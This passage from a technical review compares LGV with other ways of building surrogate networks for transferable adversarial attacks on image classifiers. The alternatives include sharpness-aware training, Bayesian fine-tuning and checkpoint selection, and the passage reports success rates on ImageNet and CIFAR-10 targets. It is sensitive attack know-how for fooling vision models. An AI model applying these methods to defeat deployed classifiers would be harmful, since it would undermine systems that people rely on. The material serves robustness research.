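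All of these surrogates, including the second network in the transplants, are ResNet-50s trained with the same settings. The results therefore don't establish that snapshots of a VGG network or a vision transformer would span an equally useful subspace, or that deviations could be transplanted between networks trained differently. Within one architecture, a transplant has no practical use for an attacker, because anyone who has another network's deviations also has its snapshots, and attacking those directly works better.

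## Later tests against other ways of building a surrogate

The original experiments compared LGV mainly with techniques that need no extra training. Later studies tested it against other ways of building a surrogate, such as training a single network to have a flat loss surface, fitting a distribution of networks, and saving checkpoints during ordinary training. In most of these tests, LGV does far better than an ordinary surrogate, but the newest competing method usually does better than LGV.

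Success rates depend so strongly on the set-up that nobody can compare figures from different papers directly. Most of the evidence comes from four papers. In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues test LGV alongside sharpness-aware training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, fine-tune a surrogate with a Bayesian method, and their follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), uses more varied targets. Li, He and colleagues compare LGV with checkpoints from ordinary training. These are the ImageNet settings and LGV's average success rates:

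| Test | ε | Surrogate | Steps | Snapshots per step | Targets | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Going Further* | 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 50 | 1 (default) | 8 convolutional, 2 transformers | 53.5% |
| *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian* | 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 50 | 1 (default) | 10 convolutional | 72.3% |
| *Improving Transferability* | 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 50 | 5 | 5 convolutional, 4 transformers, 1 other | 45.2% |
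| Li, He and colleagues | 16/255 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 40 | 4 convolutional | 85.2% |
| Li, He and colleagues | 16/255 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 40 | 4 transformers | 29.1% |

The two Bayesian papers use the same ε, surrogate architecture and number of steps, yet LGV's average is 27 points lower in the follow-up, mainly because the targets there are harder to fool. Papers also define success differently. For example, the formula in *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, counts every image whose predicted class changes as a success.

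### One flat network against forty snapshots

LGV reaches flat regions indirectly, through its learning rate. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aims for them directly. At each update it first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights:

u = ρ · g(w) / ‖g(w)‖

w ← w − η · g(w + u)

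Here g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. In a one-weight valley with curvature h, the gradient at the shifted point is h(w + ρ), so the update doesn't shrink to zero as the weight approaches the minimum from above. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, an update next to the minimum moves the weight by 0.3 if h = 100 but by 0.003 if h = 1. Plain gradient descent at this rate would converge to the minimum in both valleys, but SAM keeps jumping across the narrow one, much as gradient descent with a high learning rate would.

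People who use SAM for accuracy typically set ρ to about 0.05. Gubri and colleagues found that surrogates transferred best with a much larger value (0.3 in the main text, 0.4 in the appendix). The larger value lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. They trained their ImageNet surrogates for 90 epochs and attacked ten targets with ε = 4/255. This table gives training computation as a multiple of ordinary training, and the figures for LGV are based on its usual ten extra epochs.

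| Surrogate | Networks | Training cost | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1 | 1 | 17.8% |
| LookSAM, large ρ | 1 | 1.23 | 34.9% |
| LGV's averaged model | 1 | 1.11 | 38.7% |
| SAM, large ρ | 1 | 2 | 48.8% |
| Slight adversarial training | 1 | 4 | 49.7% |
| AGSAM, large ρ | 1 | 2 | 53.1% |
| LGV | 40 | 1.11 | 53.5% |

LookSAM saves computation by taking the extra uphill step only once every five updates. AGSAM combines two changes to SAM, one of which adapts the size of the neighbourhood to the scale of the weights. In slight adversarial training, the network learns to classify images with tiny adversarial changes.

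A single AGSAM network comes within half a point of LGV's forty snapshots, so an attacker doesn't need a varied set of networks to reach this level. An attacker who can hold only one network should prefer the AGSAM network to LGV's averaged model, since even the plain SAM network beats the averaged model on all ten targets, and does so at ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255 too.

However, LGV needs much less compute. The flat networks need a full training run at twice the usual compute, while LGV needs ten epochs and can start from a downloaded network. LookSAM is the flat method closest to LGV in training compute, but its adversarial examples transfer less well than those from either LGV's averaged model or its full set of snapshots.

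### Starting LGV from the flat network

One would expect the two methods to work well together, since SAM improves the starting model and LGV adds variety around it. Gubri and colleagues tested this by running LGV from the SAM network, again with ε = 4/255:

| Target | SAM network alone | LGV from ordinary network | LGV from SAM network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 93.3% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 70.3% | 78.1% | 74.3% |
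| ResNeXt-50 | 73.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| WideResNet-50 | 73.2% | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | 55.6% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| VGG19 | 58.2% | 64.4% | 70.3% |
| Inception v1 | 37.9% | 49.3% | 56.8% |
| Inception v3 | 20.5% | 28.8% | 31.5% |
| ViT-B | 4.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Swin-S | 8.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| **Average** | 48.8% | 53.5% | 54.7% |

Before the extra training, the SAM network is 31 points better than the ordinary one. After ten epochs at LGV's learning rate, it is only 1.2 points better. The difference is similarly small at the other two perturbation sizes, at 0.4 points for ε = 2/255 and 1.6 points for ε = 8/255.

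The most likely explanation is that the high learning rate undoes most of what SAM achieved. If the learning rate determines how sharp a region the weights can settle in, ten epochs of plain SGD at 0.05 should reach about equally flat regions from either starting point. Gubri and colleagues also suspect that SAM conflicts with the plain SGD that LGV continues with, and suggest adapting how snapshots are collected to suit SAM.

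Alternatively, the flatness might survive but not help further, because attacking many snapshots already prevents the overfitting that SAM prevents. The results for other techniques make this explanation less likely. Gubri and colleagues applied nine techniques to both networks, and switching to the SAM network raised the success rates of all but LGV by 22 to 35 points. Ghost Networks also change the network at every step, yet their success rate rose from 27.8% to 52.8%. LGV, the only technique of the nine that continued training the weights, gained almost nothing.

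Some trace of the starting model seems to survive the extra training. In the two LGV columns, the result is 4.6 points lower on ResNet-50 and 7.5 points higher on Inception v1 when training starts from SAM. With 1,000 test images, the choice of images would typically account for a difference of about two points at most. But Gubri and colleagues repeated only their CIFAR-10 experiments, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the pattern. Measuring the Hessian's largest eigenvalue for snapshots from both starts would show fairly directly how much of the flatness remains.

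An attacker who already has a SAM network gains much more from adding input diversity than from adding LGV. Input diversity raises the average success rate from 48.8% to 72.5% and needs no training. On Inception v1, SAM with input diversity reaches 87.5%, whereas LGV with a milder form of input diversity reached 71.5% in the original experiments. *Going Further* doesn't include LGV with input diversity, so it is unclear how much of this gap would remain with equal settings.

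### Sharpness-aware training at LGV's learning rate

Li, Guo and colleagues had already tried something close to the adaptation that Gubri and colleagues suggest, though they arrived at it from Bayesian statistics. They treat the target's unknown weights as a draw from a Gaussian distribution around the surrogate's weights w. They then fine-tune w so that even the worst setting in a region around it has a low loss:

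minimise over w: max L(w + Δ), with Δ limited to the likely region of the Gaussian

To first order, the worst displacement points along the gradient, so Δ = λ · g(w)/‖g(w)‖, where λ sets its length. The gradient for the fine-tuning is then approximately g(w) + H·Δ, where H is the Hessian. Nobody can store a Hessian with 25 million rows, so they estimate the product from two gradients:

H·Δ ≈ ( g(w + γΔ) − g(w) ) / γ

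With γ = 1, the expression reduces to g(w + Δ), SAM's gradient. Li, Guo and colleagues use a smaller γ, so they measure the change in the gradient over a short distance and extrapolate it to the full displacement.

The training also matches LGV's in length, learning rate and momentum, but its batches are four times as large and its weight decay is five times as strong. The attack then uses SWAG to sample new networks at every step.

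At ε = 8/255, adversarial examples from this surrogate fooled ten convolutional ImageNet targets 91.3% of the time on average, compared with 72.3% for LGV and 27.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The surrogate beat LGV on every target, by 9 points on VGG19 and 31 on PNASNet. LGV came second of the nine methods compared, more than nine points ahead of the third.

The high learning rate is not essential if the training penalises sharpness directly. Li, Guo and colleagues also ran the fine-tuning without SWAG, at a learning rate of 0.001, and added random-direction noise to the weights during the attack. This version fooled ResNet-152 90.2% of the time and Inception v3 51.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% and 45.8% for LGV. In Gubri's experiments, by contrast, ordinary training at 0.001 gave a surrogate hardly better than random noise.

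The follow-up paper adds a second term to the fine-tuning, which moves each training image in the direction that raises its loss, just as the original term moves the weights. It also adds noise to the image during the attack. An ablation, in which the two training terms are switched off in turn, gives these averages over ten targets at ε = 8/255:

| | Original images | Images moved uphill |
|---|---|---|
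| **Original weights** | 47.7% | 74.3% |
| **Weights moved uphill** | 55.6% | 75.2% |

Without either term, the method is similar to LGV and does about as well (47.7% against 45.2%). This fits poorly with Gubri's preliminary finding that SWAG makes LGV's snapshots less effective, although the noise on the images may have hidden a small drop in effectiveness here.

Moving the images adds almost 27 points, compared with 8 for moving the weights. Moving both adds less than one point over moving the images alone. Flatness in weight space therefore helps these attacks, but far less than training the network to tolerate small changes to the image. This fits the misalignment hypothesis, which is about the loss around images. It also raises the possibility that flat weights are an inefficient way to get broad peaks in image space.

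The researchers point out that moving the images resembles adversarial training, so the surrogate may simply have learned different features. The target models also differ greatly from a ResNet-50, and the ablation gives only averages, so the weight term may matter more on targets more like a ResNet-50.

### Vision transformers and other distant targets

LGV's original tests used only convolutional targets. The follow-up by Li, Guo and colleagues shows how much the choice of target matters. The next table averages its published rates at ε = 8/255 within groups of targets. "Older convolutional" means VGG-19, Inception v3, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, and the transformers are ViT-B, DeiT-B, Swin-B and BEiT-B. The last column also includes an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention.

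| Attack from a ResNet-50 | Extra epochs | Gradients per step | Older convolutional | ConvNeXt-B | Transformers | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0 | 1 | 37.3% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 20.5% |
| Input diversity | 0 | 1 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 19.2% | 44.5% |
| Noise on weights and images | 0 | 25 | 88.9% | 45.4% | 30.9% | 56.4% |
| LGV | 10 | 5 | 82.8% | 35.9% | 15.4% | 45.2% |
| Bayesian fine-tuning, both terms | 10 | 25 | 98.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 75.2% |

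LGV more than doubles the ordinary surrogate's success on transformers, but still fails about five times out of six. It does better on ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, but much worse than on the older convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-B's more modern design or training may partly explain the gap.

LGV compares less favorably with input diversity in the follow-up than in the original paper. Input diversity alone, on an unmodified ResNet-50, has nearly the same average success rate as LGV and beats it on all four transformers. It also needs no training and uses a fifth as many gradients per image. LGV is ahead by about six points on the older convolutional targets, so testing only on those would make LGV look clearly better. The two techniques combined well in the original experiments, but the follow-up doesn't include the combination.

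Adding noise to both the weights and the images also beats LGV and requires no training, though it uses five times as many gradients. Most of its advantage comes from the image noise. In a simpler version with the same random noise in all directions, perturbing the weights alone gave about 28%, and adding noise to the images raised this to 45.1%. LGV's snapshots are therefore better than random changes to the weights alone, but random changes to the image can make up the difference.

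*Going Further* reports a similar pattern for slight adversarial training. At ε = 4/255, adversarial examples from a single network trained this way fooled ViT-B 17.4% of the time and Swin-S 16.8%, about three times LGV's rates of 5.0% and 6.5%. LGV did better on all four ResNet-like targets. The evidence from both papers suggests that variety in the weights helps mostly against networks like the surrogate, while tolerance to changes in the image helps more against networks unlike it.

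Adversarially trained targets can be hard for every method. Li, Guo and colleagues attacked four such ImageNet networks, again starting from an ordinary ResNet-50. At ε = 8/255, LGV raised the success rate on an EfficientNet from 9.5% to 39.1%. But on the defended ResNet-50 and a small transformer, it raised success by only about one point, to 10.6% and 11.5%, and their own method did only half a point better than LGV on those two.

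### Checkpoints from ordinary training

Attackers who train their own surrogate can avoid LGV's extra epochs by saving checkpoints during the original run. Li, He and colleagues choose among these checkpoints by the accuracy gap, which is training accuracy minus validation accuracy and serves as a measure of overfitting. They discard checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of its final value, and give each remaining one the weight

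p = e^(−gap) / (sum of e^(−gap) over all checkpoints)

They then take checkpoints in order of weight until the weights add up to 98%. The formula makes sense only if the gap is in percentage points. A checkpoint with a gap of 2 points then has about 150 times the weight of one with a gap of 7. If the gaps were instead expressed as 0.02 and 0.07, the weights would be nearly equal and the rule would keep almost every checkpoint.

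With a ResNet-18 surrogate and ε = 16/255, adversarial examples made with the selected checkpoints fooled the convolutional ImageNet targets 89.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for LGV. On transformers, the success rates were 33.3% and 29.1%. The selected checkpoints beat LGV on all eight targets, by a modest 1.1 to 7.8 points.

The selection of checkpoints matters more than the choice between the two methods. Checkpoints picked uniformly at random reached 80.8% on the convolutional targets, less than LGV, and another random rule reached 68.5%. LGV needs no such selection because all its snapshots come from the same high learning rate.

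The two methods may also be similar. The accuracy gap usually grows during training, and this surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for 30 epochs and then 0.01 for another 30, so the selected checkpoints probably come mostly from the first 30. If so, both methods attack networks that a high learning rate has kept from overfitting, and the main difference is that LGV starts from a network that has already converged. Comparing LGV with checkpoints from only the first 30 epochs would test this.

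LGV also beat a traditional ensemble of four architectures on convolutional targets, 85.2% to 52.4%, but lost to it on transformers, 29.1% to 37.6%. The ensemble included two small transformers, which resembled those targets.

Adding transformer snapshots to LGV gave no improvement, perhaps because those snapshots transferred poorly even on their own. LGV snapshots of ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, fooled transformer targets only 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than snapshots of the ResNet-18. Selected ViT-Tiny checkpoints fooled them 45.9% of the time, and adding these to the ResNet-18 checkpoints raised success to 61.8% on transformers and 91.1% on convolutional targets.

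So a mixture of architectures can work very well, and LGV's transformer snapshots were probably the weak point. The paper doesn't mention tuning LGV's learning rate for ViT-Tiny, and a rate that suits a ResNet may move a transformer's weights too far. Until someone tunes it, we can't conclude much from this result about whether LGV can work with transformers.

Li, He and colleagues also tested surrogates that didn't share the target's training data. On CIFAR-10, their own method succeeded 98.4% of the time when the two training sets didn't overlap, and 98.2% when the surrogate's images came from a different source. They didn't run LGV under these conditions, so their tests don't show how much it depends on the target's training data.

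### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

The same paper contains LGV's worst result. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, LGV fooled four convolutional targets 62.3% of the time, compared with 91.7% for an ensemble of four architectures and 99.9% for the selected checkpoints.

This is hard to reconcile with other tests. Li, Guo and colleagues also ran LGV on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and measured 79.2% over six targets at ε = 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 that Li, He and colleagues allowed. The follow-up found nearly the same rate, 79.4%. The targets aren't identical, but a fourfold increase in ε should raise the success rate substantially. In *Going Further*, a ResNet-50 surrogate with no special technique already averaged about 84% over nine CIFAR-10 targets at ε = 8/255.

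A likely cause is that the LGV settings suited ImageNet but not CIFAR-10. Li, He and colleagues don't describe retuning them for the smaller dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 256, ten epochs take only about 2,000 updates, compared with 50,000 on ImageNet. The network would have much less time to recover from the jump in learning rate, and the snapshots would be 49 updates apart. The Bayesian papers report good results on the same dataset, so this can't be the whole explanation unless they used adjusted settings.

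The low figure is even stranger given LGV's average success rate of 86.7% against defended CIFAR-10 targets, far higher than its 62.3% against standard targets. Each defended target is an ensemble of three small ResNet-20 networks, trained with one of three defences so that the networks don't share the same weaknesses.

The relevant difference is between the ResNet-20 ensembles, with or without a defence, and the four larger targets. The average of 86.7% includes an ensemble with no defence, on which LGV reached 87.7%, so it does not show that the defences make the targets easier to fool.

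The small ResNets in the undefended ensemble are not simply easier targets, even for a ResNet-18 surrogate. LGV did 25 points better on them than on the standard targets, but all the other attacks did worse. The four-architecture surrogate fell from 91.7% to 85.9%, and the selected checkpoints fell from 99.9% to 89.7%. LGV also reached only 59.4% on the ResNet-50 target, although its surrogate belongs to the same family.

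The paper doesn't comment on this reversal. The two experiments may have used different LGV snapshots or settings, or one of the runs may have gone wrong. Repeating both with the same snapshots and reporting the surrogate's accuracy after the extra training would probably reveal the cause. The 62.3% is weak evidence that LGV does badly on small images, because two other papers found higher success with much smaller changes to the image.
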